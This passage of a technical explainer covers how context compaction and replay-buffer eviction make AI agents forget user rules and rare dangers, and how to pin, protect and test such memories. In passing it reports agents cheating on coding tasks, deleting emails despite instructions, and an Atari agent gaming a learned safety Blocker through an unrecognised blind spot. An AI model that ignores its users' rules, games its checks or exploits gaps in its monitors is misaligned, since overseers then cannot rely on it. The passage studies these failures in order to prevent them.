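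Part of this loss may come from how Wang and colleagues built the histories. The average chat history joined 128 separate conversations, so a summariser might reasonably have assumed that an instruction from the first one no longer applied. But each research history was a single, continuous task, and the open-weight models and simpler compression methods still kept only about 5% of the instructions in these histories on average. The researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real reports of software problems, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

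*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much higher figure for 44 real coding sessions, in which summaries kept 81% of the 269 constraints that users had given before compaction. The sessions used a different harness and different models, and the study defined constraints more broadly. Many of the constraints described what the agent should build, and summaries lost 6% of those. Summaries lost 36% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review, and 37% of limits on what the agent could do or change. The last two groups are the most similar to the caretaker's message.

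### Why test scores barely change

Salle and colleagues tested whether losing this much information in summaries makes agents do worse after compaction. They used long tasks in which agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs from scratch or trained small language models. They varied the number of compactions per run by triggering compaction at different context lengths, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the two GPT models averaged about 15 and 28 compactions.

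The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed whether compaction happened early or late. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at reproducing papers when compaction happened early, scoring 0.38 at the lowest trigger and about 0.60 when the trigger was 260,000 tokens or more, but its scores for rebuilding programs stayed roughly flat. No other compaction method consistently beat having the agent's own model write the summary. Using a smaller model to write the summaries made no clear difference for Claude but lowered both GPT models' scores for reproducing papers by 16 to 20 points.

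The program-building tasks also came with three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary dropped about one of the three. By the tenth compaction, nearly two were missing, and by the thirtieth, 2.65. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule has little chance of returning. Rules were lost even though the summary instructions explicitly called for constraints that should persist.

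An agent's score can reveal little about this loss. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, yet its program-building scores hardly depended on how often it compacted its context. Salle and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent can read its files again. After compaction, it can open its source code to see what it has built and run the original program to see what is missing. But the rules appeared only in the first message. Similarly, the robot could look up its remaining parcels in the delivery system, but the caretaker's instruction was only in the old context.

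Saving the full history in a file doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In one version of the experiment, the harness did this and gave the agent the file's location, but scores were no better. The researchers didn't report whether this restored any rules. An agent may search the file for details of unfinished work that is still on its list, but it has no particular reason to look for a rule if it has lost every trace of it.

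The study doesn't show that the missing rules caused cheating. The agents that cheated started before the first compaction, so a lost rule can't explain why they began. An agent that was already cheating might also have been less likely to repeat the rule in its summary. The evidence that lost rules change behaviour comes from the experiments by Chen and by Wang and colleagues, where the agent soon received a request or prompt that could lead it to break the missing rule. In ordinary work, an agent may not receive such a request or prompt for hours, if at all.

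### Pinning and its limits

The harness pins a rule by storing it separately and adding it to the context word for word after each compaction. In Chen's tests, this took about 47 tokens per rule, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. No agent broke a pinned rule in the main experiment or in a larger one with five models, where the confidence interval for the violation rate was 0 to 1.4%.

Pinning didn't make agents too cautious either. Chen gave them permitted versions of the same tasks, such as emailing a colleague instead of an outsider. The agents completed 99% of these when the rule was pinned and 90% when it was in the uncompacted history. A separate, clearly worded rule may be easier to apply correctly than the same rule among thousands of tokens of other text.

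The harness first has to identify what to pin. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read each user message and copy any constraints into a separate list, which the harness attached to the summary. This raised retention to between 90% and 95% in the three settings. When the agent had to choose between a permitted and a forbidden answer, it chose the permitted one 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54% without the list. Reading the user messages in a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds on average.

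The small model still missed 5 to 10% of the constraints, even though the researchers had written them as explicit instructions. A hint is harder to recognise. If the caretaker had written "The last robot that went through there needed a new wheel", the message would contain no rule to copy. Chen excludes constraints that the harness can't extract as a quotable rule. A program that reads only user messages also misses rules in files and tool results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reloads its main instruction file after compaction. But Anthropic warns that rules tied to particular folders or file types enter the ordinary history when the agent opens a matching file, and compaction summarises them with the rest.

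A pinned rule can also stay in context after it should have stopped applying. Yue's instruction applied only until she gave permission. If she had approved the agent's suggestions and the next compaction had dropped her approval but kept the pinned instruction, the agent would have had to ask her again. To avoid this, the harness would need to record who can cancel each rule and when it expires, and protect cancellations from compaction as carefully as the rules themselves.

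Pinned rules also take up context space. Chen found no violations when the relevant rule was among 15 unrelated ones, but a company's agent could accumulate far more. At 47 tokens each, 500 pinned rules would fill 23,500 tokens, nearly a quarter of a 100,000-token context, and the model would have to process them at every step. Once the pins exceed their limit, the harness has to decide which to drop. Claude Code restores skills (reusable sets of instructions) after compaction, but truncates long ones and drops the oldest when the total exceeds a limit. If OpenClaw can't fit all the required facts into a summary, it drops the longest identifiers first, then stops requiring some of the facts, and warns the user that the summary is incomplete.

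An agent can break a rule even when it stays in the context, as happened in the 13 sessions with deletions after a repeated instruction. When a mistake would be hard to undo, the harness can enforce the rule itself. For example, an email tool can block any deletion that lacks a recorded approval, whether or not the summary mentions the user's instruction.

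## How rare dangerous states are forgotten, and how they can be kept

A harness can pin a rule that somebody has put into words, but an agent learns about many dangers only by running into them. Its knowledge of these dangers, which consists of a few records and whatever its network learned from them, is unusually easy to lose.

### The forgetting loop

An agent can forget the same danger repeatedly. It gets hurt, trains on the record and starts to avoid the place. It then makes no new records there, and its eviction rule eventually removes the old ones. Training continues on records of other places. Because a neural network uses the same weights for every state, this training also shifts its estimate of the dangerous place's value. If that estimate rises above the one for the safe alternative, the agent goes back and gets hurt again.

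Suppose the delivery robot has 300 slots, a FIFO rule and two routes to the post room. As before, the corridor route is worth 55 points. The landing route would be worth 64 if the whole floor were level, but it is worth about 35 because one crossing in five ends in a fall. Assume training keeps the robot's estimate for the landing route at the correct 35 while the near-fall is in memory. Once the near-fall is forgotten, each delivery's training on level floor closes 10% of the gap between the estimate and 64.

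| Deliveries since the near-fall | Near-fall in memory | Estimate for the landing | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Yes | 35 | Corridor |
| 5 | No | 35 | Corridor |
| 10 | No | 46.9 | Corridor |
| 15 | No | 53.9 | Corridor |
| 17 | No | 55.8 | Landing |

The robot starts crossing the landing again at delivery 18. On average, it falls on the fifth crossing, at delivery 22, and the cycle restarts. With 3,000 slots, the near-fall would stay in memory for 50 deliveries and the cycle would last 67, so ten times the memory makes falls about a third as frequent. The 10% is an invented figure, and a real network's estimate could drift more slowly or even downwards.

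A larger buffer can also do harm. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025), a study of how learning systems lose earlier predictions, reports the best results at intermediate sizes. Very small buffers led to high and unstable forgetting, while overly large ones brought back outdated transitions and slowed learning.

The loop doesn't occur if the robot keeps its estimates in a table, with a separate entry for each state and action. An update then changes only the entry for the step it trains on. While the robot avoids the stairs, their entry stays at 35, even long after the near-fall record is gone. The robot can still lose the entry itself, as when a state graph loses a node. Tables are impractical for camera images or joint angles, though, because the agent almost never meets exactly the same state twice.

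### Adventure Seeker and intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes a game called Adventure Seeker, designed to demonstrate this loop. A player stands at a position s, between 0 and 1, on a hill that slopes up to the right. Each turn, the player moves 0.01 left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and earns a reward equal to s. Going past either edge is a catastrophe that ends the episode.

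A good, simple policy is to go right below some height and left above it. DQN, the Atari agent from the buffer-size experiments, quickly learned to avoid falling. With more training, it shifted to always going right and kept falling off. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which rises all the way to the edge. A network that no longer trains on falls is likely to extend that trend.

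They argue that unlimited memory wouldn't solve the problem if the agent sampled it uniformly, because states the policy no longer visits become a vanishing share of the training data. After 200 deliveries, or 12,000 steps, the robot's near-fall would appear in about one in 375 batches of 32 records. After 20,000 deliveries, it would appear in about one in 37,500, so the network would hardly ever train on it even though the record is still in memory.

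Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe is near. When one happens, the last few states before it go into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode go into a safe buffer. The number of states that count as dangerous is the fear radius. The fear model F trains on batches drawn half from each buffer, and the agent subtracts its output from the value it is learning:

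y = r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′).

Here y is the training target for Q(s, a), and λ sets the strength of the fear. The danger buffer never evicts anything, which is practical because catastrophes are rare and should become rarer as the agent learns.

Drawing half of each batch from the danger buffer and half from the safe buffer keeps dangerous states in training, but it also makes the fear model F overestimate the probability of danger. Its output is still useful as a warning. Suppose the robot has stood at the top of the stairs five times and fallen once. That spot might account for one of five states in the danger buffer and four of 10,000 in the safe buffer. If F fit its batches exactly, it would output 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.0004), or 99.8%, for that spot, although only one visit in five ended in a fall.

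Subtracting fear changes what the agent is trying to achieve, so Lipton and colleagues calculated how much reward this could cost. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let η* be the best possible average reward per step. If the best ordinary policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, the best policy under the penalty still earns at least

η* − λε.

The proof starts with the best ordinary policy, which would earn at least η* − λε even after the penalty is subtracted. The best policy under the penalty must earn at least that much too, so its real reward, which leaves out the penalty, is also at least η* − λε.

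With ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step for λ = 0.5, the value used for Atari, but the bound rises to 0.4 out of a maximum of 1 for λ = 40, the value used for Adventure Seeker. The guarantee is therefore useful only if good policies almost never go near the danger. Adventure Seeker makes that difficult because its most rewarding spot is just short of the edge. A second result bounds the further loss from errors in the fear model, and this bound shrinks as the model gets more training examples. Neither result limits the number of catastrophes.

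The method worked well on the simple games. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 episodes. In Cart-Pole, where the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart, DQN settled at a constant failure rate, and the agents with intrinsic fear did far better. But with a short fear radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 20 instead.

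The Atari results were more mixed. Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe. Intrinsic fear raised the score in all three games. The agent lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest it lost them about as often as it did without intrinsic fear. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, DQN never scored in the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. That gain probably has little to do with memory, because an agent that has never scored has no skill to forget. The penalty gave it something to learn from before it scored its first point.

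They also tried a simpler remedy on the two simple games, drawing catastrophic states from memory more often, but it did no better than plain DQN. They conclude that the agent needs the idea of a danger zone, and the Cart-Pole runs suggest why. Protecting only the record of the accident may not be enough. The robot can learn from its near-fall record that rolling forward at the top of the stairs is bad, but to learn that it shouldn't go through the fire door, it also needs the records from between the door and the stairs.

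### Forgetting without a replay buffer

Agents with no replay buffer go through the same loop. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to play Pong with A3C, an algorithm that learns from each short stretch of experience and then discards it. They defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle entering a zone near the bottom of the screen. For about four hours, a person watched the game and blocked every move that would have taken the paddle there. A second network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person.

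In one version, nobody blocked the agent after this first phase, but it received a penalty for causing a catastrophe that was larger than anything it could win in a game. Catastrophes became rare but never stopped. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues took an agent that still had the Blocker and counted how often it attempted a catastrophe, with and without further learning. The table shows attempts per episode.

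| How the agent chose its moves | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using its policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable move | 0.079 | 0 |

Random choice explains a few of the attempts, but most stopped when the network's weights stopped changing. In an agent that had already mastered Pong, the probability of a catastrophic move kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. When it reached three in ten, the agent would soon try the move, receive the penalty and learn to avoid it again.

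In one sense, A3C is the extreme case of eviction, with a memory that lasts 20 steps. The experiment shows that the problem persists without a replay buffer, and that its immediate cause is the change in the weights. Because A3C's memory is so short, the experiment doesn't show that an agent can forget a danger it still has on record.

Eviction affects when forgetting begins. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car on four kinds of parking space, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. PPO, which discards its experience after each round of training, quickly lost the first skill when the task changed. SAC, which had a buffer of a million steps that dropped the oldest first, kept that skill until about step 1.25 million. The skill began to decline then, although half of the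 first task's records were still in the buffer.

PPO and SAC differ in other ways too, but the timing is consistent with eviction being the cause. The networks also had enough capacity for all four tasks. When Nolle and colleagues mixed the tasks at random, each agent did about as well as when it trained on each task alone.

Returning an agent to dangerous states during training doesn't necessarily fix its behaviour. Ferguson and Law (2018), in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, trained a simulated car to reach a target without hitting the walls or a randomly moving opponent. It still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of steps, so they saved the starting state of each episode that ended badly and sometimes started new episodes from those states. The car drove more cautiously, but its average reward didn't improve.

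Ferguson and Law call their method naive and suggest that a better version might work. An episode that starts where an earlier crash began may not lead to the same crash, particularly when the opponent moves at random. They also don't report whether crashes became less frequent, so the car may have crashed less but lost about as much reward elsewhere by being more cautious. A real robot couldn't use the method as it stands, because nobody can return a building to the state it was in just before an accident.

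Dangerous behaviour can return even when the danger hasn't changed. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm had to do a series of household tasks without tipping over a coffee mug. An agent trained with CPO, a standard method for learning under safety limits, had learned to leave the mug alone while using a tap. When the task changed to pressing a button, the agent began to knock the mug over again, and the same thing happened when the button task came back later in the sequence.

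Eviction therefore explains when an agent starts to forget better than whether it forgets at all. A FIFO agent that avoids a hazard for long enough will lose its records of that hazard, which are the only data that could correct the drift in its estimates. Keeping the records makes correction possible, but the agent still has to train on them often enough and know what led up to the danger, and its policy has to follow its estimates. In Nijjer's experiment, the policy stopped following the estimates while every old episode was still in the buffer.

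### Recent memories of failure

Miao (2026), in *Learning From Failures*, tested a memory that holds only failures and consults it at every step, instead of using it just for training. When a simulated robot falls or collides, the memory stores the last few steps of the episode and the return that followed each of them. A small network learns to estimate the risk of an action from these examples. At each later step, the agent does the following:

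1. It draws five or ten candidate actions from its policy.
2. It finds stored failures that began in similar states and selects the worst of them.
3. It scores each candidate by its distance from the actions in those failures, minus its estimated risk.
4. It takes the candidate with the highest score.

With the memory, three learning algorithms needed about a third less experience on average to reach the same performance on four simulated walking tasks. Between steps 200,000 and 300,000 of training on a humanoid robot, episodes lasted an average of 829 steps with the memory and 431 without it, out of a possible 1,000. Miao also used the memory to train a policy in simulation for a real two-legged robot, which then climbed a staircase in about seven seconds. The policy trained without the memory did so badly in simulation that he never ran it on the robot.

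These results show that failures are worth keeping, but the experiments don't test the forgetting loop. Falls are very common early in training, and Miao measured how fast the agents learned, not whether they started falling again after a long safe period. He also didn't compare the failure memory with an equally large memory of ordinary experience.

*Self-ReSET* (2026) uses a failure buffer to make a language model's reasoning safer. When the model reasons its way towards something harmful, the method cuts the text off at the first unsafe step and stores the beginning. The model later practises recovering from that point. The buffer has a fixed capacity and discards its oldest entries first (FIFO), so that the stored mistakes stay close to the ones the current model makes.

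As in Lu and colleagues' bank of failures, only new failures can push out old ones, so nothing is lost if the model stops failing. But a common kind of failure can still push out a rare one. If the robot bumps into the same lift door 24 times, those failures fill a bank of 24 and push out the earlier failure at the stairs.

### Keeping extreme outcomes in proportion

A protected buffer answers the question of whether to keep a danger, but not how many records of it to keep or how much weight to give them. Statistics has an answer for the case where an agent can consider only a few outcomes. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, call it utility-weighted sampling. The agent draws each outcome o with a probability proportional to

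p(o) × |u(o) − ū|,

where p(o) is the outcome's real probability, u(o) is its utility (how good or bad it is), and ū is the average utility the agent expects. With enough samples, this choice makes the estimate of the average as steady as possible. Lieder and colleagues propose it as a model of human memory, in which extreme experiences leave stronger traces. It also works as an eviction rule, if the agent keeps each record with a probability proportional to |u − ū|.

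Suppose an action has a 0.001 chance of losing 1,000 points and otherwise changes nothing, so its average outcome is −1. Each outcome's share of memory is proportional to its probability times its distance from that average, which is 0.001 × 999 = 0.999 for the disaster and 0.999 × 1 = 0.999 for the ordinary outcome. Half the records in memory are therefore disasters, although only one outcome in 1,000 is a disaster.

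To correct for this, the agent gives each record a weight of 1/|u − ū|, which is 1/999 for a disaster and 1 for an ordinary outcome. With equal numbers of each, the weighted average is

(−1,000 × 1/999 + 0 × 1) / (1/999 + 1) = −1,

which is exactly right. Without the weights, the average is −500. If the action also earned 10 points every time, it would be worth 9 on average and the agent should take it, but the unweighted estimate would be −490. The agent would have remembered the danger perfectly and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

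The gain is largest when memory is very small. Ten records chosen at random would miss the disaster 99% of the time, while ten utility-weighted records would miss it about 0.1% of the time. In another example from Lieder and colleagues, an action such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. A person would have to imagine almost 700,000 ordinary samples to have an even chance of including the disaster, but a single utility-weighted sample would almost certainly include it.

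The correction is less accurate with few records. With ten records, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all are disasters, and the estimate is then −1,000 whatever the weights. Averaged over all possible sets of ten records, the estimate is about −2.3 instead of −1, and the all-disaster case accounts for most of the difference. The rule also needs a reasonable value for ū. Lieder and colleagues suggest zero when the agent has no better guess, but in this example that would keep ordinary outcomes out of memory, and the estimate would always be −1,000. The rule would probably also discard a near miss that carried no penalty, because it would look like an ordinary outcome.

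People seem to correct for extreme outcomes only partly. Lieder and colleagues asked participants how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in a year, from headaches to murder. The more extreme an event seemed, the more people tended to overestimate its frequency, and they overestimated murder by a factor of about 159.

*Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* found that people who learned about risks by experience tended to choose as though rare outcomes happened less often than they did. The bias was weaker when the rare outcome was also extreme, but rarity affected choices more than extremity did. Small samples are a likely cause, because someone who tries a gamble 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 5% of the time.

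Other studies support only part of this account. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, people gave rare outcomes less weight after sampling a gamble than after reading its odds. But *The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences* compared people's choices with the frequencies they had actually seen, and found little sign that they underweighted rare outcomes. If so, much of the problem is missing data, which eviction also causes.

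### The cost of remembering a danger

An accurate record of a danger can still be misleading, because the agent may just have been unlucky. A learner that repeats what went well stops trying anything that went badly at first. It discovers when it was too optimistic about an option, because it tries the option again, but it never discovers when it was too pessimistic, because it stays away. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect.

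Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias remains even if a bad start only makes the learner try an option less often. Suppose an option's rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive or once more if it is negative. The learner's final average is −0.141 in expectation, and 58.7% of learners end with a negative average.

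This happens because later tries dilute good luck more than bad luck. If the first two tries average +1, ten more tries bring the expected average down to 1/6. If the first two average −1, one more try raises the expected average only to −2/3. By the same formula, a learner that never returns after a bad start has an expected average of −0.235. More variable payoffs make the bias larger. A learner that uses Bayes' rule accounts for its sample size and has no bias on average, but in Denrell's standard case most such learners still end up underestimating the option.

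A protected hazard record can make this permanent. Suppose a lift door closes on the robot once in 1,000 trips, and that this happens on its first trip. If the robot keeps the record for ever and never takes the lift again, the accident rate in its data will stay at 100%. Under FIFO, it would eventually forget the accident, try the lift again and probably find that it is nearly always safe.

Forgetting can be useful. Denrell and March found that less reliable recall makes a learner more willing to try risky and new options, but also more likely to persist with poor ones. Eviction has the same drawback, because it removes memories of real dangers as well as memories of unlucky accidents.

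How much caution is justified depends on the stakes. Avoiding the landing adds 15 steps to each of the robot's deliveries, or 15,000 steps over 1,000 deliveries, which is enough for 250 more deliveries. That is a lot to give up if the stairs now have a gate, but perhaps little if a fall would wreck the robot.

Miao's experiments show the same trade-off. When the agent treated too many states as similar to past failures, it became too cautious, and its best return fell well below that of an agent with a stricter similarity threshold. Using only the worst matches instead of all of them reduced this problem.

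Coursey and colleagues tested a method that subtracts a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward and also discourages changes to weights that mattered in earlier tasks. In the coffee-mug tests, it cut the average safety cost to 25,014, compared with 68,818 for CPO, although the totals varied widely. But it completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO, so its lower safety cost may reflect inactivity.

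One agent with long-term and short-term replay buffers was trained to run below a speed limit. It broke the limit much less often than plain PPO, but mainly because it had learned to run so badly. Its final reward was 505, against 2,079 for plain PPO. The agent used a form of PPO, which is meant to learn from its own latest behaviour, so replay may suit other algorithms better.

### Choosing a protection

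To keep an agent from forgetting rare dangers, a designer can reserve memory slots for them, store them in a separate buffer, train a warning system on them or schedule regular checks. The table compares what happens under each method when the agent has avoided a danger for a long time.

| Protection | While the danger remains | If the danger goes away |
|---|---|---|
| Quota of slots in the main buffer | The record stays, but the network may seldom train on it | The record stays |
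| Separate buffer with a fixed share of training | The network keeps training on the record | The network keeps learning to avoid the place |
| Learned warning | The warning continues if the warning network doesn't forget | The warning continues |
| Scheduled rechecking | Each check confirms the danger, at some cost or risk | The agent finds out at the next check |

A quota uses the fewest resources of these methods. Fifty reserved slots take up 0.05% of a buffer of 100,000, but with uniform sampling, a batch of 32 would contain one of those 50 records only about once in 63 batches. If the designer stores them separately and draws a tenth of each batch from that store, every batch has about three. The network may then overfit to the few examples it trains on so often, and it will overestimate how common the danger is unless the designer corrects for the sampling. Both methods also need a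 way to recognise hazardous records when they arrive. A large penalty often identifies them, but this misses near misses that incurred no penalty.

A learned warning can protect the agent after its policy has forgotten the danger. Intrinsic fear does this indirectly, by changing the values the policy learns from, while Saunders and colleagues' Blocker checks each action before it happens and replaces dangerous ones. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, including when they connected it to an agent they had trained to seek out the forbidden zone in Pong.

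The Blocker did less well in Road Runner, where there are more ways to die. An early version worked for 16 million frames, until the agent discovered that it could earn extra points by dying in a corner of the screen that the Blocker didn't recognise as dangerous. After the researchers corrected mistakes in the Blocker's training labels, deaths fell to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent without protection. A separate warning system doesn't forget when the policy does, but it can fail in situations unlike its training examples.

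Its examples also take much less time to collect early. In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, and one in 166 was a catastrophe. Collecting 120 catastrophes therefore took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe, and collecting 120 would have taken 110 days. An agent that already avoids catastrophes produces very little data about them, so it makes sense to protect the early records before the agent reaches that point.

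Only rechecking deals with dangers that have gone. It works best alongside one of the other methods, because the robot has to remember that there is something to check. The best interval between checks depends on what they cost. Let a check cost c steps, let the detour waste d steps per delivery once the danger has gone, and let the danger have a small chance h of disappearing during any one delivery. If the robot checks every T deliveries, it spends about c/(hT) steps on checks before the danger disappears, and then wastes about dT/2 steps before it notices. The total is smallest when

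T = √(2c/(hd)).

If looking through the fire door takes 30 steps, the detour wastes 15 steps and h is one in 1,000, the robot should look about once every 63 deliveries. If the robot had to cross the landing to check, with a one-in-five chance of a fall as bad as wasting 10,000 steps, c would be about 2,000 and the best interval would be about 516 deliveries.

Crossing would also be a poor test, because the robot would have an 80% chance of crossing safely once even if the stairs were as dangerous as ever. If nothing had changed, the chance of an unbroken run of safe crossings would drop below 5% only at 14 crossings, and the robot would almost certainly fall before completing them. It should instead look from the doorway for a gate or ask the caretaker.

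## How to test an eviction policy

A designer who protects hazard records still has to test whether the protection works. The test should measure whether the records stay in memory, whether the world model still predicts the danger, and whether the agent still avoids it, because any one of these can fail while the others hold. In Nijjer's experiment, the policy lost its skill even though the data and the world model were intact.

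### What survives in memory

Let H be the set of hazard records the agent has produced and M(N) the contents of its memory at capacity N. Hazard recall is the share of those records still in memory:

recall(N) = |H ∩ M(N)| / |H|.

Measuring the share of hazard records that a rule keeps at several memory capacities shows how much memory the rule needs. Repeated records of the same hazard can distort this share. If 49 records come from a lift door and one from the stairs, a rule that loses only the stairs record scores 98%. The tester should also count the distinct hazards that have at least one surviving record, which here is one out of two.

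An eviction rule can get a low score because the memory is too small for any rule to succeed. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) calculates the least information an agent has to keep. It groups possible histories that call for the same future responses. If there are K groups, the agent needs log₂ K bits to tell them apart. Suppose each of ten doors in the delivery robot's building could be safe or dangerous. There are 2¹⁰ combinations, so the robot needs ten bits, however many corridors it has seen. A memory that stores only complete records needs far more space. If the robot needs 16 such records and has eight slots, no eviction rule can guarantee success.

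A record can also stay in storage without reaching the model. In *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations*, Liu (2026) moved old pages of conversation out of the context and left a few keywords in their place. The agent could fetch any page in full, so hazard recall would have been 100%. On 1,828 questions that required a missing page, GPT-4o mini tried to fetch one 96.3% of the time, but it chose the right page in only 56.6% of those attempts. A test should therefore also check whether the hazard record entered the prompt or, for a replay buffer, a training batch.

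### What the world model gets wrong

To measure the world model, the tester can divide the environment into regions. For region r, let qᵣ be the true chance of harm per visit, pᵣ the model's average prediction, vᵣ the region's share of visits and cᵣ the cost of the harm. The same errors can then be weighted in two ways:

error by visits = Σ vᵣ × |pᵣ − qᵣ|

error by harm = Σ cᵣ × |pᵣ − qᵣ|

Suppose 999 of every 1,000 visits are to corridors, where the robot has a 1% chance of bumping into something and losing 1 point. The other visit is to the landing, where it has a 20% chance of falling and losing 100 points.

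| Model | Predicted chance of a bump | Predicted chance of a fall | Error by visits | Error by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has forgotten the stairs | 1% | 0% | 0.0002 | 20 |
| Overestimates bumps | 2% | 20% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The model that has forgotten the stairs looks 50 times better when errors are weighted by visits, but 2,000 times worse when they are weighted by harm. The harm measure leaves out visits because a robot that avoids the landing never visits it, and the model's prediction helps determine whether the robot starts going there. The sum should cover only regions the planner could choose, because otherwise dangers the robot can never reach will dominate it.

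Tests also have to check calibration, the match between predicted and actual frequencies, region by region. In this example, 0.02% of all visits end in a fall. A model that predicts a 0.02% chance of falling everywhere is perfectly calibrated overall, but it understates the danger on the landing by a factor of 1,000. The true frequencies have to come from a simulator or separate trials, because the eviction rule has already filtered the agent's memory.

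The agent's confidence is a poor substitute for these measurements. Liu compared GPT-4o mini's responses with a key fact and with a short summary in its place. In two of four conversations, the responses were more confident without the fact. For example, the model recommended restaurants cautiously when it had a note of a peanut allergy, but fluently when the note was missing. Four cases can't show how common this is, but they show that an agent may give no sign that something is missing.

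### What the agent does

The most direct measure of behaviour is how often the agent returns to a danger it has already met:

return rate = returns to the danger / opportunities to return.

An opportunity is a decision in which the dangerous option is available and would look attractive to an agent that had forgotten the danger. Dividing by all deliveries rather than by opportunities would make almost any rule look safe, because most deliveries go nowhere near the stairs. The tester also needs the task success rate, since a robot that never leaves the depot has a return rate of zero.

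The cost of limited memory is the difference in average return between an agent with full memory and the same agent with the eviction rule. Sun, Cao and Lam (2026), in *When Classic Cache Policies Fail*, use the best possible sequence of evictions as the standard instead:

regret = Σ ℓₜ(rule) − min Σ ℓₜ(any rule).

Here ℓₜ, the loss at step t, is 1 minus the F1 score of the agent's answer. If regret grows more slowly than time, the average loss per step approaches the best possible. But this loss weights a forgotten restaurant and a forgotten allergy equally. A test of hazards would have to include a penalty for harm in ℓₜ.

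### Restoring the evicted record

Bad behaviour after an eviction doesn't prove that the eviction caused it. Comparing different tasks is especially unreliable, because tasks that need more memory also tend to be harder. Mehrotra and colleagues examined 3,592 runs of a coding agent and found that runs with higher memory demands failed more often. After they adjusted for task difficulty and length, the association was no longer statistically significant.

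A better test keeps the agent and its stream of experience fixed, changes only the eviction rule, and then restores the missing record to see whether the behaviour recovers. Mehrotra and colleagues built a set of artificial tasks for this purpose. They first checked that the agent could do the tasks when given all the information it needed. Then they limited its memory and compared three conditions: adding nothing, adding an irrelevant value of the same length, and restoring the missing value. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

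| Task | Nothing added | Irrelevant value | Missing value restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling stored values | 11.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Finding the larger of two earlier results | 64.2 | 71.4 | 100 |
| Adding earlier results, with LRU eviction | 41.0 | 44.4 | 93.4 |

The irrelevant value shows that adding just any text would not have helped. In the addition task, the memory had room for all 16 results that the next step might need, so the problem was that LRU kept the wrong ones. A memory that kept the right 16 also scored 93.4%, so the remaining 6.6 points were lost for some other reason. In the second task, a lost record may go unnoticed because a missing number often doesn't change which result is larger.

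Restoring an evicted record late may not undo the errors its absence caused. In one 64-step addition run, the agent made 19 errors at steps with missing inputs and 26 more by correctly adding numbers that were already wrong. The tester should therefore save a copy of the agent before the decision and restore the record to that copy.

Restoring the record to a replay buffer has no effect until the agent trains on it. The tester should train one copy of the robot with the near-fall restored and another with an extra corridor record, for the same number of updates. If the first copy's world model predicts the fall again but its route doesn't change, the remaining problem is in the policy. If only the first copy avoids the landing, the record is enough to repair the behaviour. But restoring the record might also repair behaviour that had gone wrong for another reason. To show that the eviction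 caused the problem, the tester needs a further copy that went through the same stream with only the near-fall protected from eviction.

### Baselines

Running an agent with no memory shows whether the test requires memory. On Reddy's household tasks, such an agent did so well that the choice of deletion rule could make little difference to the score.

Comparing a rule with random eviction shows whether the rule works better than chance. The comparison is fair only if everything else stays the same. Lia and Mazumder gave all their agents the same interface, but FIFO and the learned rule always kept the last five steps, while a competing method based on summaries kept only the last one. Some of the difference in those methods' results could come from the four extra steps.

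The score of an agent with unlimited memory is usually treated as the upper limit, though an agent can do better with less memory when old records mislead it. The unlimited-memory score can also be inflated if it leaves out histories that are too long for the prompt. *BudgetBench* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o mini answered the 500 questions in *LongMemEval*, which are about a user's past conversations with an assistant, under three prompt limits. The full history was too long in 878 of 1,500 cases, and the test program rejected those prompts. The remaining histories were shorter and probably easier, so the average score on them can't fairly be compared with that of a method that answered every question.

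### An oracle that knows the future

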